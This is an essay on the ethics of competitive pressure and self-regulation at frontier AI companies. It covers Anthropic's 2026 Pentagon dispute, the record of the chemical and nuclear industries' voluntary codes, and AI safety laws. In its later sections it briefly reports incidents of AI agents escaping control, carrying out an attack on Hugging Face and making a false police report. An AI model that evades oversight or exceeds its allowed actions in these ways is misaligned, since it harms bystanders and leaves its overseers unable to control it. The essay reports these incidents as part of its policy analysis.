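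Glover discusses the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, using the cases of a scientist in George's position and British arms sales to South Africa. If the excuse always worked, Glover points out, it would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job. It often fails because refusing has side effects. A scientist who refuses could do useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen. Refusing on principle can also make colleagues less comfortable with weapons work, whereas a scientist who takes the job and then campaigns against such work looks like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly also has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard not to do the same outside the laboratory.

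Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Safeguards across the AI industry could erode in the same way, and a company that keeps its own may slow the process.

Glover also answers the claim that one's own part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that adds a tiny risk to the lives of millions of people can't treat that risk as zero.

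#### How likely the replacement has to be

Suppose a careful company would cause 10 units of harm by supplying a service, and a careless rival would cause 12. If the careful company refuses, the expected harm depends on how likely the rival is to supply it instead.

| Chance that the rival steps in | Expected harm if the careful company refuses | Harm if it supplies the service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 10 |
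| About 83% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 |

Supplying the service does less harm than refusing only if the chance that a worse company would take over is above 83%. People who argue that "someone worse will do it" often show that a worse company exists but don't ask how likely it is to take over.

When a company holds back, a rival is almost certain to replace it if that rival already sells an equally good product to the same customer. Replacement is partial if the rival would charge more, do the job less well or need another year. Much of the competition between leading AI developers fits this second case, because they are usually a few months apart, and a few months may be enough to fix the software that a new model could attack. The claim that a rival would step in is false if no one else can do the work, or if the rivals were waiting to see what the leader did.

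Glover admits that side effects don't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do little good by refusing. But he notes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A company worth more than a trillion dollars is in Russell's position, so the excuse is weaker for it than for George.

People also seem to be selective about justifying a selfish choice by saying that somebody else would make it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports an experiment in which people didn't use this excuse when there was already a social norm against the choice. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could make the choice instead. Companies may behave differently from individuals in an experiment, but the result suggests that even a public standard nobody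 can enforce may make the excuse harder to offer.

### What competition permits

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, notes that business competition allows conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. A petrol station that cuts its prices is deliberately taking customers from the one across the street, and nobody wants its owner to consider first how it would feel to be the rival. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath justifies this by the benefits to everyone else. Competition hurts sellers but helps buyers, and the resulting prices show people throughout the economy what is scarce.

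The permission covers only competition that produces those benefits. Heath compares training for a race with taking steroids. Both put pressure on the other runners to do the same, but training improves the sport and usually the athletes' health, while steroids damage their health. Similarly, a company may win by offering lower prices or better products, but not by exploiting a *market failure*, a situation in which the pursuit of profit stops benefiting everyone else. One example is an externality, which is harm to people outside the deal, such as pollution or a threat to their safety. Another is when a seller knows about a defect that buyers can't see.

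In 1994 Hungary suffered an epidemic of lead poisoning. Doctors traced it to paprika makers who were adding ground-up old paint to the spice to improve its colour. Once some of them did this, others felt forced to follow, and officials had to remove all paprika from the country's shops.

Heath also tells managers not to break the law for profit, exploit loopholes, copy a rival's misconduct, or lobby against rules that would correct a market failure. On this account, an AI company may ruin a competitor by building a better model, but it may not gain an advantage by spending less on protection against biological weapons, because most of the people an attack would kill have no deal with the company. A company that reworded one of its own thresholds merely because its next model was about to cross it would be gaming the rules, even though it wrote them.

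#### An excuse or a justification

Heath acknowledges that managers, like athletes, face pressure to copy their rivals' misconduct, while doctors mostly don't. A surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no reason to do the same, but an athlete who takes steroids makes it very hard for the others to stay clean and still win. Heath still concludes that a rival's misconduct can provide "at best an excuse" for copying it, "never a justification".

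A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse accepts that it was wrong but reduces the blame. A company with a justification for weak safeguards could keep them indefinitely, but one with only an excuse should strengthen them as soon as it can, make up for any harm, and support rules that would relieve all companies of the competitive pressure.

Heath concedes that these rules are so demanding that competition would probably stop any company from following all of them in the near term. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that companies often couldn't follow them even if they wanted to. A factory's customers downstream might accept some pollution in exchange for cheaper goods, but the factory can't know how much. If Heath instead asks only for deals that benefit both buyer and seller, the standard is too low, because such deals can still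 ruin other people. Endörfer and Larue suggest, among other changes, a ban on exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. That version is easier to apply to AI, because a company can foresee that helping someone make a pathogen could kill people, even if it can't calculate exactly how strict a filter should be.

#### When copying a rival may be permissible

Gregory Kavka was more lenient. In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), he describes two enemies stuck in a lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Pointing a gun at somebody is normally wrong, but each may keep doing it while the other does. Kavka applies the same reasoning to a manufacturer whose life's work depends on a foreign contract. Corrupt officials demand a bribe, and competitors who regularly pay bribes are ready to take the deal. Kavka thinks the manufacturer may pay in this case, because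 the aim is self-protection and not an advantage over honest competitors.

Kavka sets four conditions, three of them drawn from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. A leading AI company would struggle to meet them if it weakened its safeguards against catastrophic misuse because a rival had done so.

| Kavka's condition | Does the AI company meet it? |
|---|---|
| No effective authority enforces the rule | Partly: some laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company chooses most of the content |
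| The rival's conduct threatens the company's survival | Doubtful for a large company with loyal customers and ample funds |
| The vital interests of owners or staff depend on the company | Doubtful, since most could find other work or bear the loss |
| These interests outweigh the harm to bystanders and to competitors who still follow the rule | No, if the misuse could kill large numbers of people |

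The last condition is the most important. In a variant of the lift example, Kavka fills the lift with children who could die in a shootout, and finds it highly debatable whether either enemy may keep pointing a gun. A company that weakens its protection against biological weapons puts bystanders in the position of those children. It also takes business from any competitor that has kept its protection, and free-rides on that competitor's restraint.

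Kavka argues that industry leaders have a special duty to follow the rules because others are more likely to copy them. This contradicts the common intuition that leading companies deserve the most leeway because they face the most competitive pressure. Kavka's argument does give companies some leeway on less important rules. If every rival published its test results a month late, and the only company that took the time to publish promptly lost customers as a result, a short delay might be permissible.

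### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic lost government business because it insisted on limits on military use of its AI. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

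The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes that ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

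On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also claimed in the petition that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

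These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier. They don't settle whether Anthropic was right to refuse the two uses, since the company could be right and still lose in court.

The Pentagon has a serious moral argument too. Voters can remove a government and judges can review its conduct, but neither the public nor the armed forces chose Anthropic's executives. Commanders also have reason to worry about relying on a product whose maker might interfere with it over a disagreement. But a supplier that declines to sell something isn't taking control of military decisions, and the law may not yet forbid every serious wrong that a new technology makes possible. Heath calls the law "a blunt instrument" for that reason. Anthropic's position was between refusing to sell and taking control, because it wanted to keep selling to the military on its own conditions.

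#### Did the refusal depend on what rivals would do?

If the two uses are wrong, Anthropic's duty to refuse to take part in them is a duty not to harm people, and a competitor's willingness to supply them doesn't remove it. Murphy's and Miller's limits would matter only if somebody argued that Anthropic should also stop the Pentagon from buying the same service elsewhere. Heath's account supports the same conclusion, because the people under surveillance or in the path of the weapons are not parties to the contract. A competitor's acceptance would give Anthropic at best an excuse to accept as well.

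On Glover's approach, the value of Anthropic's refusal depends much more on the Pentagon's alternatives. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military work, so the Pentagon could turn to them. If one of them accepted "all lawful purposes" and its models worked equally well, Anthropic's refusal would protect nobody directly. If its models were worse or took a year to install, the refusal would delay the uses Anthropic refused to allow. If the other company insisted on the same two limits, Anthropic's example might have helped make those limits normal.

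The dispute's side effects could be good or bad. It drew public attention to uses of AI that might otherwise have gone unnoticed in a contract. But every other supplier has now seen what can happen to a company that insists on limits, and that could lead them to insist on fewer and fewer.

This refusal is in some tension with Anthropic's main defence of its business, which is that powerful AI is safer if a careful company helps to build it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms to keep out a less careful supplier. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks, as Williams might, that some uses are wrong no matter who would otherwise supply them. They can also be consistent on Glover's view. A company that builds a model decides how to train and protect it, so its care can reduce the harm. But if it sells the model for all lawful purposes, the customer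 decides how to use it, and the supplier's good intentions make much less difference.

### How much credit for a costly refusal

Glover's paper separates the judgement of an act from the judgement of the person who does it. This suggests a way to assess Anthropic's refusal without giving the company full credit because the refusal cost it money, or none because somebody else could supply the service. We can admire people for honesty or a horror of killing and still think those qualities sometimes lead them to the wrong decision. In Williams's other famous example, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Glover thinks Jim should shoot, but sees a fine quality in a man who can't bring himself to do it. Glover has less patience with a man who refuses in order to preserve his integrity, because other people die as a result.

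Anthropic was right to refuse the two uses if they are wrong or dangerous enough to justify it. The cost doesn't make the refusal right, since a company can also lose money on a foolish principle. If a rival takes over the work completely, Anthropic deserves little credit for protecting the public.

The cost to Anthropic is better evidence of its character. It kept to its limits when the customer was its own government, which is hard to explain as mere advertising. But the contract was worth about a quarter of one per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November share sale, although the restrictions on contractors could cost it much more. The company may not have expected so severe a response when it refused, and it could also gain staff and customers who admired the refusal. One decision about military contracts is also weak evidence of how the company would behave if safety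 required it to give up its place among the leading developers.

The refusal also covered only domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. People in other countries could reasonably ask why they deserve less protection, and the limit on weapons still allows systems that choose targets and ask a person to approve them. Critics of Anthropic's other military work, such as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, can therefore accept that it was right to refuse and still object to what it was willing to sell.

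The system did badly in this case, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. The limits on two very serious uses of AI depended on a private contract negotiation, and the government penalised the supplier that asked for them. If the limits are sound, they should be in law, where they would bind every supplier and the Pentagon would not have to rely on any company's conscience, and if they are unsound, a company shouldn't be able to impose them through its terms of sale. For such cases, Heath advises focusing less on competitors' motives and more on the rules they compete under.

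### Whether admitting the problem excuses anything

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, the company writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It concedes that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science affect its work, and that it isn't creating Claude as an ideal actor in an ideal world would, but says it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

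A company in bad circumstances may have only bad options, and it would probably be unfair to condemn it for failing to do what no company in its position could. For example, if Anthropic can't protect its models against the most capable states without government help, it isn't to blame for lacking that protection, though it can still be to blame for building a model that needs it.

Admitting to competitive pressure doesn't in itself excuse a company's decisions. Whether the pressure was strong enough to reduce the blame for a particular decision depends on how much the company stood to lose and who bore the risk. Citing competition in general establishes neither, just as a taxi driver couldn't excuse an accident by saying that the trade is competitive. Anthropic's statement about full responsibility suggests that it accepts this.

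Competitive pressure is also a weaker excuse for a company that helps create it. Amodei has acknowledged that the leading company speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic can't describe the race purely as something others impose on it. The same is true of OpenAI and Google.

A company that says its circumstances are bad takes on a further obligation to help change them. On Heath's account, lobbying against a rule that would correct a market failure is worse than merely exploiting the failure, because it keeps everyone else trapped too. Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53 counts in its favour. Support for a law that cost Anthropic more than it cost its competitors would also count, and would be harder to mistake for self-interest.

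## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

The chemical, nuclear and other hazardous industries have also faced the problem that careful companies bear costs that careless ones avoid, and several wrote voluntary codes to deal with it. Researchers have since compared companies that joined such codes with those that didn't, so there is better evidence about these codes than about AI companies' frameworks, most of which are less than three years old.

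### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

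The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it required no particular results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone.

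#### Did members pollute less?

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

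The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but members of Responsible Care didn't improve faster than other companies. In the simpler version of the analysis, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although this estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

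After 1990, companies outside the programme began cutting their emissions faster, while members kept about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. They also acknowledge members may have reported their emissions more fully than others did. Members would then have looked dirtier than they were in 1990 and had fewer easy cuts left to make.

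A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, members would improve slowly even if the help was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method using Dow Chemical. Suppose political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey leads the company to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then joins too, although nothing there has changed. If many such plants become cleaner or dirtier than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

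Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so for a typical plant the increase offset more than three years of reductions.

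The method assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't affect pollution at the company's other plants. The study would make the programme look better than it was if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and also used it in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the analysis. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither study found that the programme reduced its members' pollution.

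The same two economists reached a more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion is visible and damages a company's reputation immediately, whereas few people notice if a factory's emissions fall more slowly than they should. If so, voluntary codes may do more to prevent failures that the public would see.

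The industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme had changed, pointing to a modernised management system and a new compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Lenox attributed the industry's cleaner record mostly to public pressure and more efficient production. In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The disappointing results on pollution therefore apply to the programme's first version, in which companies assessed their own compliance and none lost its membership.

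### Why the first version attracted and protected poor performers

A shared reputation gives each company an incentive to let the others pay for improving it. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies. If one of them spends $10 million on cleaning up, the industry's better reputation is worth $2 million to each of the ten. The clean-up is worth $20 million in total, but the company that pays for it loses $8 million. If all ten clean up, each gains a net $10 million. If only nine do, the tenth gains $18 million without spending anything. Economists call benefiting from others' spending in this way *free riding*.

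A very large company has less reason to free ride. If one company had 60% of the industry's sales, it might receive $12 million of the $20 million and would clean up even if nobody else did. King and Lenox found that larger companies, better-known ones and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care, which fits this reasoning.

King and Lenox also found that companies joined more often if they polluted more than others in the same branch, or worked in a dirtier branch. This is *adverse selection*, in which an offer mainly attracts the people one would least want to accept it. Membership gave companies some protection after an accident, because they could show that they had followed accepted practice, and this is most useful to a company that expects to need it. Dirtier companies may also have joined for the innocent reason that they had the most to learn, and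 King and Lenox found no sign that such companies rushed to join after 1990.

A code can also make careless companies harder to identify. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. King and Lenox say a common code may be a "smoke screen", since every member can point to the same principles and logo.

The chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, ran a stricter programme. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that their association suspended several companies that missed its first deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three that refused to submit their environmental policies for an outside check, and it later expelled nine that refused an inspection of their premises. By April 2000 inspectors had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their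 systems and pay for another visit.

The distributors were stricter because their suppliers checked on them. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to do so, and a manufacturer could switch to another distributor. Many distributors also preferred one common inspection to a separate one by each supplier. Nash concluded that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the businesses they trade with. But she had no data on whether the distributors became safer, and called for studies to find out.

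Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion can keep poor performers from joining. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, similarly suggests that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on somebody forcing the few free riders to comply too.

### Rules adopted for show

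A company can adopt a code and change almost nothing. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the general pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt the structures that society expects of them, such as plans, departments and evaluations, because these make them look legitimate. They then keep the structures separate from their daily work, a practice sociologists call *decoupling*. Managers may do this in good faith, believing that having the plan is what matters.

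Responsible Care's early inspections could not reliably show whether members' management systems worked. From 1994, members could invite a team to review these systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. According to Nash, the team would confirm that a company had a written plan for responding to transport accidents, but would not assess whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it.

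Nash also describes a study of how 16 medium-sized chemical companies used the programme. Some, which the researchers called drifters, did little more than write down what they already did. Others used it mainly to advertise a strong environmental record. A third group found it valuable for improving their practices, and a fourth, already strong, put significant resources into going further. The programme's effect therefore depended largely on how much a company's managers had cared beforehand. But all 16 had begun to check how their carriers handled chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that didn't meet their criteria.

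AI companies' frameworks can have the same weakness. Anthropic had real filters against misuse, but checking its documents would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in those filters.

### When companies kept a promise to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what separates promises that companies keep from promises made for show. Their *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. It examines whether some plants' compliance improved after they committed to finding and reporting their own violations.

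Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has less reason to keep it once the threat passes, whereas regular inspection gives it a continuing reason. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to follow through.

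Regulators don't choose at random which plants to watch, so some of the difference may come from the plants themselves. All the plants were also subject to a law with penalties. The study therefore shows how self-regulation can add to a working system of enforcement, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace one.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The most encouraging example comes from nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It grades each plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses the operator in front of its peers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting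 premiums, so operators with bad grades pay more for insurance.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed that another serious accident at any American plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had good reason to care how the others trained their staff. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

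The institute could also turn to the federal regulator, the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Because every member knew the institute could do this, it rarely needed to.

Rees's case is hard to test the way researchers tested Responsible Care. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at about the same time, there are no outside companies to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the effect of those rules is hard to separate from that of the industry's programme. King and Lenox point out that nuclear power had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that regulation reduced competition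 between nuclear companies. An operator that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

### Codes that forestall law

Industries often write codes to avoid regulation, and Nash suggests that environmental codes in the United States served mainly that purpose. Nash found that only about seven of the country's thousands of national trade associations had such a code. Most of the seven belonged to industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug companies' products also harm people, but the companies had no plans for a code because the public thought fairly well of them.

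A code written for that reason can still do some good. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain why in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which is costly, so an industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily improving enough that the law is no longer worth campaigning for.

Suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, but campaigning for it would burden the public as much as 40 tonnes of pollution. A successful campaign would then benefit the public as much as a 60-tonne cut would. If the industry voluntarily cuts 61 tonnes, the public does slightly better without a campaign, and the industry avoids cutting the other 39. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that toxic emissions in the United States fell more where conservation groups had more members, which they used as a sign that regulation was more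 likely.

How much the industry offers to cut depends on how credible the threat of a campaign is. If the campaign would be as bad for the public as 90 tonnes of pollution, the industry could prevent it by cutting just 11 tonnes. The public must also be able to see whether the industry keeps its promise. If the industry promises to cut 61 tonnes and cuts only 20, the public may find out after the campaign has disbanded, when restarting it would be expensive.

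This reasoning fits some of what has happened in AI. Companies made their broadest promises in 2023 and 2024, when governments were pressing for them, and Anthropic cited the political turn against regulation as one reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. But the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a draft for California's Senate Bill 53.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes face outside pressure from campaigners or a possible law, have clear and impartial checks on compliance, and give members a forum to discuss and revise the rules.

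| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Nuclear power | Largely |
| A reputation that all share | Nuclear power, chemicals | Partly |
| Little competition for customers | Nuclear power | No |
| Impartial checks | Chemical distributors, nuclear power | Partly; reviewers need the company's consent |
| A penalty that members fear | Chemical distributors | Rarely |
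| Settled measures of harm | Chemicals, where they exposed slow progress | No, for catastrophic risks |
| A regulator able to step in | Nuclear power | Not at the federal level in the United States |

There are only a few leading AI developers, so each can watch the others, and each has a lot to lose if the public turns against AI. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped led Anthropic to search its own records, much as an accident at one reactor would prompt checks at other reactors.

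But AI companies' reputations are less closely tied to one another than those of chemical makers. Nash observes that chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents and seldom notices their benefits. AI companies, like drug companies, sell directly to the public under well-known names. Anthropic presents itself as the careful one, so it might hope to gain customers after an accident at a rival. That gives a company a reason to be safer than its competitors, but less reason to help them improve.

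Competition also makes it harder for AI companies to share what they learn. Nuclear operators lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of its research because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. Competition law often restricts how far companies may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

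The lack of a settled measure of harm may be the most serious gap. The law already required factories to report their emissions of each chemical. Without that data, King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't speeding up its members' improvement. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies choose most of their own tests and decide which results to publish. If their frameworks were failing as Responsible Care did, outsiders might have no data to show it.

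The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could require inspections and expel members that refused them, as the chemical distributors' association did. Expulsion worked for the distributors because their suppliers cared about it, so large customers of AI companies would probably have to insist on membership. Otherwise a company could leave the forum and keep selling, while the remaining members paid for inspections alone. Proposals to copy the financial industry's self-regulation are meant to prevent this by having the state require membership.

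## Laws and pledges that build on companies' own rules

Critics often say that self-regulation without law is meaningless. They may mean that companies' rules don't change how the companies act, that nobody can rely on the rules, or that private companies have no right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

A company's own rules can change what it does. OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra when early test results came close to a threshold the company had set, and Anthropic developed its filters partly because its policy required them before it could launch a model. In the chemical industry, a voluntary code seems to have reduced accidents, though it didn't reduce pollution.

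It is easier to argue that nobody can rely on the rules, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But outsiders have reason to doubt a good test result if a model's testers know that a bad one could stop the company's work. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several AI companies of breaking their own rules.

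The objection about legitimacy would remain even if every company kept every promise. If a company decides that a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable, the people who would die never agreed to that risk, however carefully the company acts. A democratic legislature could agree on their behalf, but only by making a decision about the risk itself. A law that only punishes companies for breaking their own rules makes companies more likely to follow those rules, but still lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

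### Penalties that don't need an AI law

Staff can resign, customers can leave and investors can sell their shares when a company breaks its word, but they have to find out about the breach first, and they may not want the company to be more careful. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and risks losing the investors who would fund its next model. Anthropic's shares rose at first after it announced its November pause, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. Investors also have reason to worry about lawsuits. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

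Breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal, but misleading the public about it may be illegal. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of incident. A court has yet to test the complaint's allegations.

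The state is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community. The nuisance claim could matter more for other companies, because a company can create a public nuisance whatever it has promised. A law on deception alone gives companies a reason to say nothing about their testing, since a company that has never discussed its testing can't have misled anyone about it.

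Private groups can sue too. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving several companies' agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company can't escape liability by saying its agents acted on their own.

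These cases show that AI companies already operate under some enforceable law. But lawsuits are slow and usually come after the harm is done. Thomas adds that a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages deters it less than it should.

### When the state enforces a company's own rules

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the classic account of enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules suited to its own operations, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff do most of the checking, and the regulator oversees them. The state can punish the company for breaking the approved rules.

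This design is attractive because a company knows its own operations better than an official does and can update its rules faster than a legislature can change a law. But the company may write rules that are easy to keep, so the regulator's approval is important. The main AI laws copy the rest of the design but generally don't require a regulator to approve a company's framework before it takes effect.

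| Law | When duties start | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State officials, with whom developers must register |
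| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 for new models | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether a company is complying. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

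Companies can choose whether to sign the European code of practice, but they must meet the AI Act duties it covers either way. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gallagher wrote this spring that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, and a 3% fine would be $600 million.

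#### Why a company might promise less

Suppose company A promises to let outsiders test every new model for four weeks before release, while company B promises outside testing "as appropriate". Both release a model after two weeks of outside testing. Only A has broken its framework, although both did the same thing. A's lawyers will probably suggest B's wording the next time A revises its framework.

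Larger fines make this worse if the law doesn't say what a framework must contain. If A thinks it has a 10% chance of missing its own deadline, a $1 million fine gives the promise an expected cost of $100,000, which A can easily ignore. A $600 million fine raises that to $60 million, so A would try much harder to keep the promise but would also have a much stronger reason not to make it.

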